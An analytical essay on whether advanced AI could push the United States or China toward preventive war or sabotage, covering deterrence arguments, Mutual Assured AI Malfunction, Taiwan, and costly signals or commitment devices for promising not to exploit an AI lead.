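In the two-year example, A attacked because its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.1. Some writers think that advanced AI could cause a fall that steep between the United States and China, and that the side about to lose would have reason to attack first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Delaney restates it in Fearon's terms. It depends on five premises:

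1. Advanced AI would give its first owner a decisive advantage.
2. A rival would see the advantage coming while it could still act.
3. An attack would stop the leader and not merely delay it.
4. Attacking would cost the rival less than submitting.
5. No promise by the leader would be enough to reassure the rival.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be only 17 per cent. But the premises affect one another. A sudden jump in AI is more likely to bring a decisive advantage than slow progress is, but it gives a rival less time to notice. If the weaker side's nuclear weapons would still work after such a jump, the advantage would not be decisive, and the weaker side could also punish a broken promise.

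### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its economy might outgrow the rest of the world's, it might invent weapons that nobody could counter, or it might find a way to disarm its nuclear rivals. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that the sole owner of a superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

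Fearon gives the fullest reply in his 2025 essay for Perry World House, where he uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To put a nuclear-armed rival at its mercy, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch or stop almost all of them in flight. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

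A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and many would depend on hardware that can fail. Nobody can test such an operation in advance, so Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. As an invented example, suppose a rival has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The attacker would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent per launcher, the chance would be 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of retaliation. The attacker could not run real trials to find out which figure was right.

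The rival can also make itself harder to predict. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between lines of attack, an AGI cannot know the choice before the order goes out, because it lacks the information needed to predict the toss. Decoys make real weapons harder to find. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer.

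Cyberattacks might disable a rival's nuclear command systems, but Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could also disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect its radio orders with printed tables of random codes.

A near-perfect missile defence would face similar problems, since missiles can change course unpredictably and hide among decoys. Even if the defence worked, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release nuclear-armed underwater drones near its ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

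Fearon's example of a poor but secure North Korea suggests that a much larger economy would not solve the problem either. Even with thousands more nuclear warheads, the United States has been unable to make North Korea stop developing its own. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and a country defending its survival can outbid a richer one that has less at stake.

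Fearon concedes that an AGI able to brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons would get around these precautions. He regards such powers as fanciful, and thinks it is hard to discuss policy usefully once people can assume any ability that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't necessarily improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that humans wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

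This objection shows that nobody can rule out a decisive advantage, but it doesn't make one likely. The problem of testing would also be hard for a superintelligence to avoid, because its owner would have to risk losing whole cities on an operation that nobody had ever tried. However, Fearon's argument covers only the survival of states with well-prepared nuclear forces, not their less vital territory. He accepts that AGI could help a country defeat a state without nuclear weapons. An advantage in cyberwarfare could also greatly strengthen one side's conventional forces for a while.

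### Whether a rival would see it coming

A government would launch a preventive attack only if it recognised that its rival was about to pull ahead. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. They say an early stage may already have begun, because coding agents now do much of the engineering work in AI.

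People disagree about how fast AI will progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Rendall and colleagues report that the predicted dates for AGI have since moved much closer. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if people keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down.

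The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. If progress becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead is equivalent to a five-year lead at the old pace. But a rival that spends three months confirming a breakthrough and planning an attack falls behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress.

Experts also differ on how far apart the United States and China are likely to be in AI. In their chapter for Perry World House, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach the important milestones at nearly the same time, too close together for the leader to reshape the international order. They add that nobody would be sure how large a lead was or how long it would last. In the same collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China may be content to follow the United States, copying American advances and putting them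 to better use.

Neither government could determine when to attack from an estimate of the gap in months. According to Rendall and colleagues, assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and frequently wrong. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. If so, there would be no obvious moment when waiting another month became intolerable. He adds that discoveries will take years to test and manufacture, which would give a rival more time to respond.

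Gradual progress doesn't remove the danger. In the model of gradual decline, very patient states would still fight over a shift in power spread across ten years if war did little enough damage. But a war between nuclear powers would destroy a great deal, and after several years of slow decline a state would probably have better options than attacking.

### Whether an attack would stop the leader

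An attack on AI could have many kinds of target, unlike Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which had one obvious target. Mueller's chapter for Perry World House mentions laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build or finance them. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. It might do lasting damage by destroying a chip factory that takes years to replace, or by corrupting a model without its developer noticing.

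Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is also large and varied, which makes it hard to cripple. Destroying a data centre doesn't erase what researchers have learned there, or copies of the model stored elsewhere. An attack might also persuade the victim to put far more money into AI and move the work to protected sites.

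Delay can still be valuable in a close race. Suppose China is six months behind and an attack sets the United States back by nine months. China would then be three months ahead, but the United States would have the same reason to attack that China had. Each successful attack would give the victim a motive to strike back, if it still could. If China were five years behind, a nine-month delay would do little except antagonise a stronger rival. China would also lose the chance to copy whatever it destroyed, so espionage might serve it better than sabotage.

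### Whether attacking would cost less than submitting

In the original two-year example, A loses only 0.1 by fighting. Suppose both sides have nuclear weapons, so A would instead lose 1.5, three quarters of the total value of the two years' stakes. A still has a 0.7 chance of winning both years' stakes if it fights now, so fighting is worth 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1. If A waits, it can get the whole stake this year and nothing next year, for a total of 1. A is therefore better off waiting, even though its power will fall by as much as in the original example, where it attacked.

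That calculation leaves out the possibility that A fears subjugation, meaning that B would overthrow its government or take away its independence. Let S be the loss A attaches to subjugation, beyond losing the stake. If subjugation is certain when A waits and impossible when it fights, waiting is worth 1 − S, so A fights only if S is above 1.1.

The results are sensitive to the cost of war. The last column in the table shows the lowest probability A must assign to subjugation for attacking to be worthwhile, assuming A counts subjugation as a loss of 10 and war would remove the danger completely.

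| Cost of war to A | Value of fighting now | Loss from subjugation above which A fights | Probability of subjugation needed if the loss is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 11 per cent |
| 5 | −3.6 | 4.6 | 46 per cent |
| 10 | −8.6 | 9.6 | 96 per cent |

A government that dreads subjugation much more than war might therefore attack even if the risk of subjugation is fairly small. A government that thinks war would be almost as bad would attack only if it were nearly certain of being subjugated otherwise.

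War may not remove the danger either. A would lose the war with a probability of 0.3, and B could then subjugate it anyway. With a war cost of 1.5, this raises the threshold for S from 1.1 to about 1.6. If A thinks the chance of subjugation is 50 per cent without an attack and 25 per cent with one, the threshold rises to 4.4. A's incentive to attack depends on how much an attack would reduce the danger, so doubts about whether it would work raise the threshold, as do doubts about whether AI would be decisive.

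Fearon's argument also bears on whether B's threat is credible. Next year B would win a war with probability 0.9, but if A's nuclear weapons still work and war also costs B 1.5, attacking is worth 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 to B, which is worse than leaving A alone. B would gain by attacking only if it could cut its cost of war below 0.9, for example by finding a way to avoid most of the retaliation. So A has little reason to fear subjugation if it trusts its nuclear forces, even when it expects to lose a conventional war.

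Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do the same to avoid a decisive disadvantage. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller cites Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation.

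A government that would not start a war might still attempt sabotage. Suppose a secret cyberattack would itself lose A 0.05 and had a one in ten chance of escalating into the war worth −0.1. Escalation would leave A 1.1 worse off than waiting, so the expected loss from the attack is 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16. If the attack reduces the probability of subjugation by 10 percentage points, it is worthwhile once S exceeds 1.6. The war in the earlier example reduced that probability by 25 points but was worthwhile only if S exceeded 4.4.

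Mueller therefore expects small or deniable attacks to be harder to deter than large ones. A victim might not know whom to punish, and a threat to answer a corrupted training run with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. But attacks small enough to hide may also do little damage. Mueller advises governments not to try such attacks against a serious adversary unless they are ready for the attack to become public and the conflict to escalate.

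### Taiwan

Taiwan, which China claims and the United States might defend, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Taiwan's chip factories, like Fearon's mountain pass, are a source of future power. If both governments came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power, each would have more reason to fight for the island, or at least to deny the other the factories.

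A crisis over Taiwan could also make an attack on AI facilities more attractive. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B will start a war anyway, and that being struck first would cut A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5. A war would be worth −0.5 to A if B started it, compared with −0.1 if A did. The threshold for S above which A would attack would then fall from 1.1 to 0.7. If striking first gave no advantage, the crisis would not change the threshold, because A would be no worse off letting B start the war.

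In his chapter for Perry World House, Mueller notes that either country might attack the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan, even if AI had not caused the war. The attacker would already be suffering most of the harm that fighting brings, and could hope to weaken its enemy's economy or force it to make concessions.

### Whether any promise would be enough

The leader could promise to share the benefits of AI and respect its rivals' independence, but once it had a decisive strategic advantage, it could break that promise without fear of punishment. Delaney therefore sees the lack of credible commitments as the most serious obstacle to a deal.

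Monitoring can't fully replace trust between AGI rivals. The model in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, like Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, implies that the threat of punishment becomes a weaker deterrent to cheating as AGI approaches. Once AGI looks imminent, perhaps only arrangements that affect what each side gets after it arrives can still deter cheating.

This premise is much weaker if the advantage is not decisive. A state that keeps working nuclear weapons can still enforce its rival's most important promise, which is not to invade or overthrow it. The promises it cannot enforce may then concern trade or influence, and losses there are less likely to justify a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but to prevent an attack, that help would have to arrive before the shift in power.

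### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the fear of losing the race to keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each state would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, so no state would try. Mazarr explains that the sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. MAIM is one part of a strategy that also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals.

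The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. In bargaining terms, MAIM would enforce restraint without trusting anyone's promise. The threatened punishment would come before the shift in power, while the weaker side could still carry it out. If the threat worked, both sides could avoid the most dangerous part of the race without any sabotage taking place.

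Mazarr and two RAND colleagues object that the threat is not credible because an attacker would have to hit so many targets. They also doubt that spies could provide good enough information to justify an attack, especially when nobody can say when to launch it. A developer might even speed up, hoping to reach superintelligence before its rival struck, since it could then block the attack. Mazarr worries more that both sides would watch each other with near paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

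He thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both being ready to strike first. Mueller's Perry World House chapter raises another problem. If the punishment for sabotage is sabotage in return, a state that is losing the race may gladly accept the exchange, because it gives up less than its rival does. Delaney and Peter Wildeford have also argued that mutual sabotage probably won't work, even though Delaney takes the danger of a decisive advantage seriously.

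Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have written a response to critics. The original proposal also contains a partial answer to the objection about targets, because a state that wants to stop one attempt at superintelligence does not have to destroy an entire industry. Spoiling the critical training run might be enough, if the state can find it and the developer cannot quickly start again. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also present MAIM partly as a prediction, writing that states "will not sit by quietly" while a rival seeks a monopoly. If they are right, governments would have a reason to sabotage each other even if no one adopted MAIM as a policy, and discussing the threat openly might at least make it easier to anticipate.

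That defence does not resolve the objection about timing. A deterrent threat works best when both sides know what would trigger it. If one government considers a large training run normal business and the other considers it a bid for dominance, the first may provoke an attack it never expected. Mueller points out that explicit red lines also have a drawback, because a rival can safely do anything that stops just short of them.

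MAIM also requires each side's AI industry to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have raised the idea of deliberately leaving American infrastructure exposed to reassure other states. Mueller thinks this would be hard because the industry is so large and mostly privately owned. Many of MAIM's critics recommend the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI facilities so that nobody could hope to gain by attacking them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, along with new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, as a way to avoid disaster on the path to AGI, whoever gets there first.

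Resilience measures reduce what an attacker can expect to achieve, and most of them don't threaten anyone directly. But if a rival fears subjugation, hardening data centres can itself look like a coming shift in power. The rival can attack them today but may be unable to in two years, so it has a reason to attack before the work is finished. The danger is smaller if the rival trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it, because it then doesn't need to be able to destroy anyone's data centres.

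### Attacks based on mistaken beliefs

A government decides whether to attack based on what it believes about AI. Mueller argues in his Perry World House chapter that leaders' expectations about AGI, and about who will get it first, matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. In the earlier calculation with a war cost of 1.5, A would attack if it believed the probability of subjugation was 11 per cent, even if the true probability was zero. So even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, a government he has not persuaded might still start a war.

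The leading country may find it hard to correct such a belief. Its government could say that its AI is nowhere near decisive, but it would say the same if it were hiding a breakthrough. Its companies, meanwhile, tell investors that their products will transform the world. Mueller advises the leader not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI when its rival feels insecure, though he admits that companies that profit from high expectations influence these perceptions much more than the American government does.

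RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview with Frelinger and Mueller, makes a similar point about the claim that the first country to reach AGI will inevitably dominate the world. Frelinger describes some of the resulting fears as self-induced. A government that makes this claim to win support for its own AI programme also gives its rival a reason to think losing the race would be intolerable.

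The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI might become, they could help create the fear that leads to an attack, but keeping quiet would leave leaders unprepared and make any sudden discovery more alarming. Advisers can reduce the problem by explaining the limits that Fearon describes as well as the dangers, so that a government that comes to take AI seriously does not also conclude that its nuclear deterrent is about to fail.

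Disbelief can also prevent an attack. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but leave them careless about losing control of AI. According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government currently seems to expect a sudden and decisive defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that these views could change if a single dramatic threshold seemed near.

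Uncertainty about one's own forces can make war more or less likely. Fearon suggests that if both sides fear hidden flaws or intrusions in their military systems, they may become more reluctant to begin any complicated operation, which would slightly favor peace. But he thinks leaders are more likely to attempt a nuclear first strike out of mutual fear in a crisis than as part of a long-standing plan to win. Kreps's concern about ambiguity before AGI applies most strongly in such a crisis, because a government that suspects its deterrent is failing may not have time to find out whether it is.

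### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine the question most directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They develop a framework of the variables that affect preventive war and apply it to three scenarios for AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they draw the second conclusion about preventive attacks in general, which need not lead to war.

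The five premises give some reasons to think that a monopolist might be more likely to attack than a state without AGI. The monopolist has seen the technology work, while a state without it has to guess what it will do. The monopolist may also be better able to find and disable a rival's project, and may expect to suffer less in return. It faces the same commitment problem in reverse, because its advantage will shrink once the rival catches up. But it still has to worry about retaliation if the rival has nuclear weapons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, even though the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

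Role-playing games provide some evidence of how people might behave under this pressure. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which teams represent governments and technology companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time. However, the players faced no real retaliation, and because they knew the game was about transformative AI, they had less reason than real leaders to doubt that it was coming.

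A more specialised game, Breakwater, is about when rivals in the AI race would turn to cyberattacks or military force, and how their beliefs about the pace of progress affect the risks they take. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of the game, but these are too limited to support an estimate of how often real governments would attack.

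The evidence supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of a deliberate war between the United States and China over AI alone. It is less reassuring about sabotage, because a government might hope to hide it and would need a much smaller expected benefit to find it worthwhile. In his Perry World House chapter, Mueller warns that an incident short of war can grow into a small war and then a large one. A cyberattack on a data centre during a crisis over Taiwan could start that process even if neither government had ever thought a preventive war worth fighting.

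## Promises not to exploit a lead

A state that expects to pull far ahead in AI has a reason to reassure its rivals, because a frightened rival might attack before the lead becomes decisive. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use such a lead to threaten their survival, a strategy they call restraint. Under this strategy, the United States could still build the most powerful AI and become much richer than its rivals, as long as it did not subjugate them.

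An announcement alone wouldn't be credible, because a side that intended to exploit its lead could make the same promise. Patell and Guest therefore look for costly signals, which a side planning to break its promise would be less willing to send, and for foreclosure guarantees, which would make subjugation very difficult or impossible.

### Why today's assurances may not last

An assurance has to restrain a state that will be far stronger by the time it is tempted to break its promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A government's behaviour while other countries can retaliate is poor evidence of how it will behave once they cannot. Fixed penalties also deter less as a country's economy grows. If a country with a $30 trillion economy would lose $100 billion by breaking a promise, the penalty equals about 0.33 per cent of a year's output. If AI made the economy ten times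 larger, the same penalty would equal about 0.03 per cent.

A government that promises not to exploit its lead may later change its aims, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. In game theory, a player's type is a characteristic that the other players cannot observe. Here, it is how much the leading state would want to use a decisive advantage against its rivals. Standard models of costly signals assume that a player's type never changes, but elections bring in new leaders, and power may change the leaders who stay. No official has ever held this much power, so rivals have no record from which to predict how a leader would use it.

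### Four kinds of costly signal

Fearon distinguished tying hands from sunk costs in 1997, and the political scientist Kai Quek set out four kinds of costly signal in 2021. The four kinds differ in when the state takes a loss and whether it takes that loss even if it keeps its promise.

| Signal | When the state pays | If it keeps its promise | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, which would be embarrassing to break |
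| Sunk cost | Now | It has still paid | Money already spent on research into making AI obey rules about sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later | It still pays | A commitment to fund that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers the payment | AI chips or money left with a third party as a deposit |

Governments usually send such signals to show that they are willing to fight. A state that builds bomb shelters, for example, pays for them up front and recovers some of the cost only if war comes, when the shelters reduce its losses. To show restraint, a state needs to pay an upfront cost that it can recover by leaving its rivals alone.

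The research in the table would be a weak signal in any case. As Patell and Guest point out, developers and governments want AI systems to follow rules anyway, so funding this research reveals little about how they would treat other countries.

### A game between a leader and its rival

In an appendix, Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between a leading state and its rival:

1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive. Only the leader learns which, though both sides know the odds.
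2. The leader sends a signal of size m, which can be zero.
3. The rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, which ends the game, or waits.
4. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Each side loses c in a war. If the rival waits and the leader never uses its advantage, both sides get 0. If the leader does use it, the rival loses S, which is more than c. An aggressive leader gains G from this, and a restrained leader gains nothing. If the signal ties the leader's hands, a leader that uses its advantage also loses m.

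Let c = 3, S = 10 and G = 6, all invented numbers. If the penalty m is at least 6, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking its promise, so both types make the promise and keep it, and the rival has no reason to attack. If the penalty is only 4, an aggressive leader still makes the promise, because it gains 2 by breaking it later, whereas refusing to make it would start a war in which the leader loses 3. Since both types make the same promise, the rival learns nothing from it and attacks if it already thought the leader more than 30 per cent likely to be aggressive.

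A large enough penalty therefore keeps the peace without revealing whether the leader is restrained. In this basic game, none of the four signals can distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one that is waiting to act. The aggressive leader gains more from avoiding a preventive war, so it will copy any signal that would prevent one.

A sunk cost cannot show that a leader is restrained. A restrained leader would pay up to 3 to prevent a war that would cost it 3. An aggressive leader would pay up to 9, because it would avoid the war and also gain 6 from exploiting its advantage later. Any payment too large for the aggressive leader is therefore too large for the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Neither signal changes what the leader does once it has the advantage, because it pays the same amount whether or not it exploits that advantage. But a deposit works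 like tied hands, and keeps the peace if the leader would forfeit at least 6 by exploiting its advantage.

Patell and Guest find one situation in which an aggressive leader would reveal itself. If such a leader fears that its rival will catch up unless it uses its advantage, restraint lowers its payoff. When that loss is at least 3 and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 9, the leader would rather fight at once than make the promise. A restrained leader could then prove its good intentions by tying its hands or leaving a deposit. But a war with the aggressive leader would still happen, and the penalty would have to be 50% larger than the one that prevents war in the basic game.

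The type shift problem matters when the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government. Even a rival certain that today's leader is restrained will then attack if the chance of an aggressive successor exceeds c/S, which is 30 per cent here. A large enough penalty would restrain the successor too, so the rival would not need to predict who would hold office. But it is hard to find a penalty that would still hurt a state with overwhelming power.

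### Penalties for a state that has already won

Concern for its reputation may not be enough to make a leading state keep its promise. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if their own country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need anyone's cooperation. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since ruling the world by force may be less attractive than outgrowing everyone peacefully, but they doubt that this reason would be strong enough.

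The United States could make breaking a promise not to exploit a lead more politically damaging at home by requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Patell and Guest define a first strike as any surprise attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, whether or not it involves nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over much sooner. Congress would also have to close exceptions that let a president withhold information about covert action from most of its members.

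Other institutional steps include appointing officials with a record of respecting sovereignty and giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes. They are feasible now, though each is weak evidence on its own. New rules for AI-designed weapons could backfire by leading a rival to think such weapons are close.

A deposit held in escrow by an independent third party would impose a more concrete penalty, but the United States could wait to attack until it got the deposit back. Patell and Guest suggest avoiding this by permanently housing many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

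The size of the deposit is harder to settle. A sum large enough to deter a dominant state might be politically impossible to hand over, and AI-driven growth could make a smaller one trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive United States might also try to retake the deposit by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy what it held.

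Another proposal is automatic degradation, in which a system that detects an American first strike disables American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic system would be dangerous if an adversary could fake evidence of a strike and cripple the United States. Giving someone the power to override the system would reduce that danger, but an aggressive government could then use the override to keep its own assets running.

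Patell and Guest present escrow and automatic degradation as speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and far from obvious that it should.

### Removing the option to dominate

A foreclosure guarantee would protect a rival even from a government that wanted to subjugate it. One version would ensure that AI systems lack the abilities needed for domination. Another would allow those abilities but make the systems refuse to use them for domination, even on the government's orders.

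Developers could start with their model specifications, which describe how their AI systems should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already endorsed in the UN Charter. The addition would have some value as a signal even if American officials could get around it. It would not yet be a guarantee, because developers cannot make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply remove its refusals.

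Hardware might enforce limits more firmly. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms on AI chips that could stop a system from acquiring particular abilities. They estimate that these might take several years to develop. Even then, an AI system that could not design weapons might make general scientific discoveries that people later turned into weapons. Blocking that research too would sacrifice much of the benefit of powerful AI.

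Rivals would have to check that the AI systems they know about obey the limits and that the United States has no hidden systems. Finding hidden systems could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* argues that a state whose AI industry is opaque even to its own government cannot prove that it is keeping an agreement. Every AI system that helps build its successor would also have to pass the limits on to it. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for making rules permanent could just as easily make bad rules permanent, and could make an AI system harder to correct if something went wrong.

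In 1986, Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, so that a country could defend itself with them but not strike first. To reassure a rival, they would have to make up most of the country's arsenal, and the rival would have to be confident that the country was not producing unrestricted weapons. The shields would also need to detect attacks correctly, even though their owner would have a reason to trigger them with a fake attack and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real one.

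A simpler limit might be more practical. A missile could disable itself whenever it entered a particular country's airspace, which would require it to determine only its location, not who had started the war. Nuclear weapons already carry locks that prevent unauthorised launches, but these restrain individuals rather than the state that owns the weapons. Active shields for a whole military remain speculative.

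### Other ways to reassure a rival

In his chapter for Perry World House, Mueller recommends making peace more rewarding as well as making attacks harder. American and Chinese companies could exchange technology or develop some AI together. Even a multinational project without China might reassure Chinese leaders if they believed that America's allies would moderate American behaviour.

A promised reward is as easy to withdraw as a promise of restraint. Mueller therefore favours benefits that continue only while both sides behave well, so that each has something to lose at every stage. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals will believe actions over words, so a little restraint may change few minds about a government that has raced hard. For now, he thinks reassurance may work better with other countries than between the United States and China. Some measures also have conflicting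 effects. Sharing technology, for example, may reduce a rival's suspicion, but it also gives the rival better means of attack.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which would commit the country that is behind as well as the one ahead. He also wants the United States to show visible restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for pledges to solve the problem, but thinks the governments could build on them, for example by cooperating against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. The two countries' leaders set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) suggests that this agreement could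 become a foundation for talks on mutual restraint.

Pledges are only one part of Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would also gather better intelligence on other countries' AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. If the United States and a rival stayed roughly level, neither would have to rely much on the other's promises. Staying level is most plausible if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects. After a sudden jump, the country left behind would have to depend on its own resilience and the leading country's promises.

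The Rideout strategy from Frelinger and Mueller relies even less on promises. It draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and is not a plan to win the AI race or slow it down. Its defensive measures protect the country that adopts them. China could not learn from these measures what the United States would do with a lead, but it could adopt similar ones and would then have less to fear.

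The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* recommends that countries agree in advance to share both the benefits of AI and the power it brings. Many people and institutions value power for its own sake, so a share of the income might not satisfy them. Countries may also disagree about what division is fair, and progress could be too fast for them to settle this once it becomes urgent. The commitment problem is another reason to share power before anyone has a decisive advantage, because a rival that already controls part of the AI, or of the computers it runs on, has some means of resisting if the leader breaks its word.

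### AI as a commitment device

AI might supply some of the enforcement that international politics lacks. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that an AI inspector could examine a country's weapons or laboratories and reveal only whether the country was keeping an agreement. An AI that both sides understood could also judge whether someone had broken a treaty and impose a penalty. Some researchers instead propose that AI systems themselves follow treaties, which Patell and Guest compare to writing sovereignty into a model specification.

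An AI judge would need control over something the leader could not bear to lose, such as a large deposit. Both sides would also have to trust the judge, and the weaker side might reasonably suspect that the country with the best AI could deceive or alter it. According to the essay, the world is a long way from such trust, and the danger of war will probably rise before the tools are ready. The essay therefore recommends developing them faster, and tentatively lists arms inspection and automated negotiation among the priorities.

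Detecting lies would solve only part of the problem. If an AI could reliably tell whether a president meant a promise, a leading country that intended restraint could distinguish itself from an aggressive one. But the test could not show what the next president would want, or how power would change the current one.

### Whether restraint gives too much away

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States itself, because a preventive war would be extremely costly even if the United States won. This is their reply to the possible objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

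In the game, this reply is stronger for a restrained leader than for an aggressive one. A restrained leader gives up nothing it wants by making the promise, so any reduction in the danger of war is a gain. With the earlier numbers, an aggressive leader gives up a possible gain of 6 to avoid a possible loss of 3. It prefers a binding promise only if it thinks an attack is more than two thirds likely without one. The objection therefore appeals most to people who want to dominate the country's rivals and doubt that those rivals would fight.

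A state's ability to bind itself may also give its rivals more reason to threaten it into accepting further commitments. Patell and Guest do not solve this problem, but they suggest focusing on mechanisms that protect sovereignty and are of little use for enforcing other demands.

### How much assurance a rival needs

A more serious objection is that no promise would hold once a state had a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest largely accept this for the worst case. If a rival were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and would want to use it, the available measures would probably not fully reassure the rival. But a real rival would be unsure whether the advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain it, and what the United States would do with it.

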